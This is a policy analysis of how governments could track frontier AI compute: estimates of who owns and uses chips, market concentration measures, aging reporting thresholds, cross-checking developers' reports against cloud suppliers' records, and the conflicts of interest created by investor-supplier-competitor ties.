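The 2023 order needed two duties because most of the largest owners of compute are not the companies that use it to build frontier models. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025 for research and for training and serving their models.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Main owners of the chips |
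|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceXAI |

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents and owned almost none of them. Microsoft and Amazon owned about 6 million between them, but neither has a laboratory on the list. Google owned 5 million, more than three times what Google DeepMind used. Some chips sold by December were not yet running, which explains part of the difference. Google also says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. SpaceXAI is the only company whose position as an owner is a good guide to its position as a user.

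A single contract can change which developer uses a cluster. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. The payment is part of a total of up to $15 billion a year. Based on December 2025 figures, this would cut SpaceXAI's compute use by about half and raise Anthropic's by a quarter, without changing who owns the site. A register of owners would not show the change, and a register of users updated once a year might not show it for months.

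### Why a low index does not rule out users

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to use. The five developers' total of 6.1 million is 38 percent of that. If chips take six months, only about 12 million were operating, and the share rises to 51 percent. Epoch AI concluded from slightly earlier estimates that the five probably used less than half.

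At 16 million, the squares of the five shares add up to about 325. If thousands of small users share the rest, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is also about 325, the same as for about 31 equal users. If every other user were as large as OpenAI, the index would be about 1,000. In both cases, use is less concentrated than ownership, because the five hyperscalers alone add about 1,240 points to the ownership index.

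The calculation treats all AI compute as one market, which makes the market look unconcentrated by antitrust standards and suggests that a duty on users would have to cover a great many firms. The other 62 percent includes chips that rank posts on Instagram, choose advertisements, generate images, run scientific simulations and serve models that anyone can download. Hardly any of this belongs in the total if the aim is to learn about the development of the most capable models.

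For that aim, reports from these five developers would probably cover most of the relevant activity in the United States. Epoch AI considers them the five with the most compute, though not necessarily the best models. It does not know how much compute the laboratories inside Microsoft and Amazon use, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek produce models not far behind. Nobody has published each company's share of frontier training, so the coverage can't be given as a percentage. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations avoids relying on a list of companies, because it covers any developer under the law's jurisdiction that reaches it.

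### If the leading developers' share grows

OpenAI and Anthropic together used between 15 and 20 percent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, and their share is rising. OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its computing power each year, while the world's total has roughly tripled. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that started with a combined 20 percent and kept up that pace would increase their share by a third each year. It would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five.

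If the two users split their combined share equally, their contribution to the HHI would rise from 200 points to 3,200. After almost four years, when their combined share reached 60 percent, their contribution would pass 1,800 points, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in US merger guidelines. A duty on two users would then cover more of the world's compute than a duty on the five hyperscalers covers today. The regulator could use developers' reports to measure total compute as well as frontier training, and the distinction between the two markets would matter much less.

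Epoch AI does not expect this to continue indefinitely. As the leading developers run out of compute to take over from other users, their growth has to slow to the industry's rate, unless the industry speeds up. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

The reports could also become harder to check if OpenAI and Anthropic buy their own chips, which Epoch AI says both are reportedly interested in doing. A developer that rents chips leaves a record with the company that owns them, but there is no such record when the developer owns and runs the chips itself.

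### Checking developers' reports against suppliers' records

A developer may understate its compute to stay below a threshold or to hide its plans from rivals. It may also overstate its compute to impress investors. Self-reported figures therefore need a second source. Sastry and colleagues proposed that both cloud providers and developers report training compute.

Epoch AI's two estimates of OpenAI's computing capacity give some idea of how closely different sources can agree. The main estimate converts the 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity that OpenAI said it had at the end of 2025 into chips, which gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents. The other converts OpenAI's reported cloud spending that year, $16.3 billion, into chips at market prices, which gives 1.64 million, a difference of 6 percent. For the end of 2024, the same two methods give 384,000 and 506,000, about 30 percent apart. Officials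 with the actual contracts could do better, because they would not have to guess the prices.

Honest companies can produce records that seem to conflict. Anthropic reportedly spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power capacity, about 74 percent of OpenAI's. OpenAI is a competitor, so its figure may be biased. The figure may also be right, because Anthropic rents many cheaper chips from Amazon and Google, and much of its capacity may have arrived late in the year. To make a useful comparison, a regulator would have to ask the developer and its suppliers to report the same quantity for the same date.

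Officials could use annual totals to detect that a developer has left out half its fleet, but not a single training run. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could provide about 15 billion H100-hours in a year, and a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million, less than half a percent of that. Officials would need the cloud provider's records for individual clusters to find a missing run of that size.

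OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 48 percent of the compute in Epoch AI's table, and they rent nearly all of it. For most of the rest, the developer and the owner are parts of the same company. This is one reason Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind is so wide. Outsiders can estimate how many chips Google has, but only Google knows how it divides them. Chip sellers' records can be used to check Google's or Meta's total, but not how much of it went to training.

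The state laws offer two other sources of information. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that large developers in Illinois will need an independent audit every year, which neither California nor New York requires. An auditor who can inspect training records could compare internal runs with what the developer has disclosed. Employees are the other source. A researcher who worked on an undeclared run knows more about it than any supplier, and the California and Illinois laws protect employees who raise safety concerns.

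A duty to report use also needs a definition of use. Microsoft has run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and this may have used up to 25 percent as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI excludes this compute from its figure for OpenAI but includes the equivalent for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for it and OpenAI did not. Without a legal definition, two developers in similar positions could report totals that are not comparable, or a developer and its cloud provider could both report the same chips.

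### How thresholds age

When Biden signed his order, a cluster at the threshold, about 50,500 H100s, was exceptional. OpenAI's entire fleet amounted to about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, roughly twice the threshold. Two years later, the threshold was equal to 3 percent of OpenAI's fleet, and a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, more than nine times the threshold.

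This growth also brings in more companies. Owners other than the seven largest and China had 3.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 65 clusters at the threshold if every chip were in one. The true number is lower, but it could easily exceed the department's estimate of 15 companies. Falling chip prices also bring more companies over the threshold for training. Epoch AI finds that AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a run that cost $135 million in 2024 would cost about $80 million in 2026 and $47 million in 2028.

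Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers produce an equally capable model with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026. That is well below the American states' threshold and only slightly above the EU's.

Raising the threshold keeps the number of companies it covers small but exempts increasingly capable models, and lowering it to include those models also brings in many more companies. A regulator that mainly wants to follow the leading developers can keep raising the threshold. One worried about a particular dangerous ability needs to lower it over time or test models for that ability directly.

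The laws differ in how easily officials can make such changes. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly, and the European Commission can amend the EU's without a new act of parliament. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The department has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Outsiders could more easily verify whether a company meets a threshold based on rented chip-hours than one based on operations, because the cloud provider has billing records.

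### Training across several sites

The 2023 order counted only machines in a single data centre, and a company with a large campus could easily have disputed what counted as one. A company with 470,000 H100-equivalents split equally among ten buildings could have called each building a separate data centre with 47,000, just below the threshold. The 2024 proposal solved this by counting all machines with fast enough connections between them, wherever they were. It counted them "transitively", so if one building had a fast link to a second, and the second had one to a third, all three belonged to the same cluster.

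That definition depends on the speed of the links. Two sites with 40,000 H100s each would form a reportable cluster with a 400-gigabit connection between them, but not with a 200-gigabit one. A slower link makes it harder to train one model across both sites, though developers can make it easier by exchanging results less often.

A threshold for training runs does not have this weakness, because the operations count wherever they take place. But a developer's report is harder to check when the run is spread across several suppliers. By 2026 Anthropic was renting from Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, and OpenAI had at least five cloud suppliers. If a developer divided a run evenly among four suppliers, officials would have to add up four sets of records to check its report, and could miss a quarter of the run if they lacked one supplier's records.

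### Users nobody has identified

Epoch AI can say little about who uses the compute outside the five developers. Even its ownership data has a large "Other" category, which includes dozens of small cloud companies, research laboratories, and businesses that buy their own chips. The category also includes many projects supported by governments outside the United States. Such government-supported projects accounted for about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Many owners in this category rent out their chips, so identifying the owner would not by itself identify the user.

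This gap does little to weaken a reporting duty on frontier developers, who are few, well known and easy to penalise. It is a serious problem if the aim is to find barred customers, because they will not report themselves.

Suppliers' records can help identify the companies that should report. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 mentions an "AI research and deployment company" that accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI takes this to be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Nvidia could therefore identify its largest indirect user. It is much less likely to know who is renting 2,000 chips from a small cloud company, and a government looking for that customer would have to ask the cloud company.

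## Cloud and chip companies that would report on their partners and rivals

Checking a developer's reports against its suppliers' records works best when the supplier has nothing to gain or lose from the result, which is rare among the largest AI companies. Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic, sell it computing power and develop models that compete with it. Microsoft has the same three relationships with OpenAI. Concentration measures based on market shares treat all five as separate companies.

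### How the companies are tied together

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to provide information about their partnerships. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what FTC staff learned. The companies' documents go up to September 2024, and the staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

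By late 2024, Microsoft had publicly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Anthropic had received $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google. The developers promised to spend much of this money on their investors' clouds, including at least $4 billion at Amazon and $3 billion at Google. One cloud company noted internally that it was taking little risk, because if its partner ran out of money, it could use the equipment itself or resell the capacity.

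The sums have since grown. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it and Microsoft announced that Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of the company and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A year later, Anthropic disclosed its own ties in its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, so the Amazon commitment is about a seventh of the total.

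Amazon was expected to own 14.7 percent of Anthropic after its listing, and Google 13.7 percent, according to an amended filing in November. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that neither stake carries voting rights. Amazon's stake would rise to 23.8 percent if it converted all its loans to Anthropic into shares.

Anthropic also sells through cloud companies, whose marketplaces brought in 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion of $16.3 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* adds that Microsoft, too, sells Anthropic computing power, resells its models and competes with it.

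Jackson and Hogg find that such agreements are increasingly common at every level of AI infrastructure. Nvidia, for example, has owned shares in CoreWeave since 2023. In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that, until April 2032, Nvidia would buy any capacity CoreWeave could not rent to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. If Nvidia reported something that drove away CoreWeave's customers, Nvidia would lose chip sales and its stake in CoreWeave would fall in value. It might also have to pay for the unrented capacity.

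Anthropic rents Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which owns the rival developer SpaceXAI. *Anthropic*, an article on the trade site Pulse 2.0, values the deal at nearly $45 billion and reports that it has expanded to Colossus 2, where SpaceXAI trains its own models. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has also said that the company reserves the right to take back the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm, which makes the arrangement a supply risk for Anthropic. SpaceX therefore already claims a private version of the power that a licensing scheme would give a regulator, and would be using it against a competitor.

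### The modified Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists have a version of the HHI (the sum of squared market shares) that takes shared ownership into account. Timothy Bresnahan and Steven Salop developed it for joint ventures in 1986, and Daniel O'Brien and Salop extended it in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000). In the simplest case, firm A owns a fraction β of its competitor B but has no say in how B is run. The modified index is then

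modified HHI = HHI + β × s_A × s_B

where s_A and s_B are the two firms' percentage market shares.

Suppose A has 40 percent of a market, and B and two other firms have 20 percent each. The ordinary HHI is 2,800. If A buys a non-voting stake of 15 percent in B, the added term is 0.15 × 40 × 20, or 120 points, for a modified HHI of 2,920. A full merger of A and B would add 1,600 points.

Control can matter far more than the size of the stake. If A's 15 percent stake somehow let it make all of B's decisions, the added term would be (β + 1/β) × s_A × s_B, or about 5,450 points, more than three times the effect of a merger. A would keep all of its own profits but receive only 15 percent of B's, so it would gain from running B badly and sending B's customers to A.

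The modified HHI is meant to measure the incentive to raise prices. When A raises its price, some of its customers switch to B, and A gets back part of the lost profit through its shares in B. In a standard model where firms choose how much to produce, the industry's average profit margin rises in proportion to the modified HHI.

This calculation is little help in judging whether a cloud provider would report honestly on its customer. Anthropic has no share of the cloud market, so Amazon's stake adds 0.147 × s_A × 0, or zero, in that market. The stake would add something in the market for AI models, where the two companies compete. But even there, Anthropic's $110 billion cloud commitment and SpaceX's lease would add nothing, because they are contracts and not shareholdings.

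Whether a company reports faithfully depends on how much it would lose by reporting, the penalty for staying silent and the chance of being caught. A penalty that would deter an ordinary supplier may therefore not deter a large shareholder. For example, at the price range for Anthropic's listing, Amazon's stake in Anthropic would be worth $135 billion to $150 billion. If Amazon found an unreported training run, and disclosing it would lower Anthropic's value by 1 percent, Amazon would lose about $1.4 billion on its stake. With a 50 percent chance of being caught, the penalty for staying silent would have to exceed $2.8 billion to outweigh that loss. There is no evidence that Amazon would conceal such a run, and a scandal could cost it much more than a fine.

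### Reasons to report too little or too much

A supplier that benefits from its customer's success may overlook problems, while one that competes with its customer may exaggerate them or refuse service too readily. Many large suppliers have both incentives.

| Company that would report | Customer | Reasons to report too little | Reasons to report too much or refuse service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Shares and cloud revenue | Its own competing models |
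| Amazon | Anthropic | Shares, cloud revenue and resale of Anthropic's models | Its own competing models |
| Google | Anthropic | Shares, cloud revenue and resale of Anthropic's models | Its own competing models |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | Rent | SpaceXAI's competing models |
| Nvidia | CoreWeave | Shares, chip sales and the promise to buy unsold capacity | Few, unless CoreWeave moves to other chips |

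The table cannot show which incentive is stronger, and the stronger one may change, for example if a supplier's own models improve enough to replace its partner's.

A reporting scheme could also give suppliers commercially useful information. A cloud provider that has to ask why a customer wants 30,000 chips may learn when a competitor plans to train its next model.

Cloud companies already learn a lot about the AI developers they partner with. The FTC staff found that one cloud company received its partner's weekly revenue trends and news of its customers, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. At least one partnership allowed engineers to work inside the other company. For OpenAI and Anthropic, answering questions about a training run would probably add little to what their largest suppliers know. The risk is greater for a start-up that rents from Google without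 such a partnership, because it would be giving a competitor information it never agreed to share.

### Filing directly, separating staff and using auditors

The simplest protection is for each company to report only to the regulator. A developer might declare that it used 60 million chip-hours in a quarter. If one cloud provider reported selling it 45 million and another 25 million, the regulator would find 10 million chip-hours missing from the declaration. Neither provider would need to see what the developer had declared or what the other had sold.

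Under direct filing, a provider can still observe its own machines, and the regulator's follow-up questions can give information away. If officials ask a provider about a particular cluster, its managers may guess that the customer is training something important there. The regulator also ends up with a valuable collection of secrets. The FTC's study used direct filing, and the staff protected confidential details by removing or combining them before publishing. But the study took a year, and a company can finish a large training run in about three months.

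Keeping the reports confidential matters because competitors can use information about each other's output to fix prices. Jackson and Hogg describe a cartel that raised the price of computer memory between 1998 and 2002. Its members included Samsung, Hynix (now SK hynix) and Micron, which make most of today's high-bandwidth memory. A public register of each firm's quarterly shipments could help them coordinate again. Publishing industry-wide totals after a delay would be much safer.

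Companies can also set up information barriers, so that staff who check customers cannot share what they learn with those who develop models or make investments. When Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, China's competition authority required it to protect other companies' confidential information and keep its GPU and networking teams separate. Jackson and Hogg note that the authority has reportedly opened a case over possible breaches of its conditions for the purchase. The case suggests how difficult it is for an outsider to tell whether a barrier is working, though it does not establish that information leaked.

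Even with an information barrier inside Amazon, some executives would be responsible for both the cloud business and the investment in Anthropic. The barrier would also not affect information that Anthropic has to provide under its contracts. Most importantly, it would address only the misuse of information. Compliance staff would still be tempted to report too little, because they work for a company that profits from Anthropic's success.

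Independent auditors can address that temptation if someone other than the company chooses and pays them. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and three other economists describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Auditors hired by the plants often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a second group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

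Auditing a training run is difficult because the auditor needs access to billing systems and cluster records, and most people who understand them have worked for a large AI or cloud company. An annual audit also finds a missing report long after the run has finished, so it is more useful for deterring a provider from falsifying its records than for catching a developer in time.

### Competition policy and the need for a few large firms

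A government that regulates compute through a few large companies benefits from market concentration, while its competition authority may be trying to reduce it. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman go further than most authorities in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), where they consider separating businesses at different stages of the AI supply chain and requiring them to treat customers equally. Separation would also remove much of the conflict of interest in reporting, because a cloud company that could not develop or own AI models would have no partner to protect or rival to harm.

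The UK's cloud investigation, which grew out of a 2023 market study by the communications regulator, Ofcom, shows how slowly such policies move. In July 2025, an inquiry group at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Microsoft each had up to 40 percent of the UK market and that customers very rarely switched providers, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions*. At 40 percent each, the two companies alone would add 3,200 points to the HHI, more than twice Akimitsu's worldwide figure for cloud infrastructure.

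The group recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would have let it impose binding rules on them. In March 2026, the CMA's board chose voluntary commitments instead (Kirkwood, 2026, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*). In October, the CMA reported that both companies had begun connecting their data centres to those of rivals, starting with Google, and had dropped data transfer fees for customers who change providers. The CMA may still open a full investigation and plans another update in spring 2027.

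The CMA is also considering strategic market status for Microsoft's business software. Its *Proposed decision* (2026), updated on 2 December, gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision. The status would let the CMA act on how Microsoft licenses software for use in competing clouds, according to *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026), a summary by the law firm Macfarlanes.

Transfer fees were never much of an obstacle for a customer who wanted to hide a large training run by moving it between providers. At a typical list price of 9 US cents per gigabyte, moving 10 terabytes of a half-trained model costs about $900, while a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $135 million in 2024. Adapting the software to another provider's systems is a bigger barrier. The FTC staff found signs that OpenAI was still moving its work to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the companies' partnership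 began.

One of the British measures might help a reporting scheme. The authority wants Amazon and Microsoft to improve how customers' identities and access rights work across clouds. If a customer had a consistent identity at several providers, a regulator could more easily combine the providers' records on that customer.

A duty on owners would be harder to supervise if ownership of AI compute were less concentrated. If each of the five hyperscalers lost a fifth of its share to small companies, their combined share would fall from 71 percent to about 57 percent. Assuming none of those companies was larger than SpaceXAI, a regulator that wanted to cover 70 percent of AI compute would then need to include at least ten owners, up from five at the end of 2025, which is still manageable.

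Officials who look only at last year's figures can easily miss fast-growing companies. Jackson and Hogg suggest that competition authorities consider shares of forward orders in markets where companies grow quickly. A regulator could use the same figures to warn companies that are about to cross a reporting threshold.

A regulator's dependence on a few companies may be a greater danger than competition policy. An agency that gets most of its information from five firms has a reason to oppose measures that would increase that number to fifty, and the five can cite their usefulness to the agency when a competition authority investigates them. Assigning information collection and competition enforcement to separate agencies would reduce this risk, though the agencies would have to agree on when they can share companies' records.

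### Whether duties keep new companies out

Critics fear that regulation will protect large companies because they can spread its fixed costs over more revenue. Evidence from banking, the model for customer checks at cloud providers, supports this concern. *Scale Matters* (2016), by Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Neely, found that compliance made up nearly 9 percent of non-interest expenses at American community banks with assets under $100 million, and about 3 percent at those with $1 billion to $10 billion.

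Cloud customers or chip sellers might respond to a compute rule by favoring large companies, as websites did under European privacy law. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology companies that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, websites cut their use of these companies by 15 percent for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small ones, and concentration rose by 17 percent. The websites were choosing suppliers that seemed safe, so the law helped large companies even without imposing higher costs on small ones.

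Both examples involve rules that also apply to small firms, and exempting them with a high threshold avoids most of the fixed cost. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have taken each developer or cluster owner roughly 330 hours a year. At $200 an hour, that comes to $66,000, or only 0.05 percent of the price of one training run at the reporting threshold.

Access to chips is probably a much larger obstacle for newcomers. One cloud company in the FTC's study wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups because they needed GPUs for short periods and could not commit to long contracts. A licensing requirement could make this worse by adding delay, as the US foundry rule does for unapproved chip designers. Exempting a new company from some of the forms would not help.

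Thresholds also give companies a reason to stay small. French firms face many additional labour rules once they have 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that unusually many firms stay just below 50. A data-centre owner might keep its clusters just below a size threshold.

There is no direct evidence on how reporting or licensing duties for compute affect whether new firms enter the market. President Biden's reporting order lasted only 15 months, and the American state laws on frontier developers are too recent to show an effect. Exempting small firms would leave a count of very large training runs nearly complete, but if the exemption were meant to help new cloud providers, barred customers would also know which providers to use.
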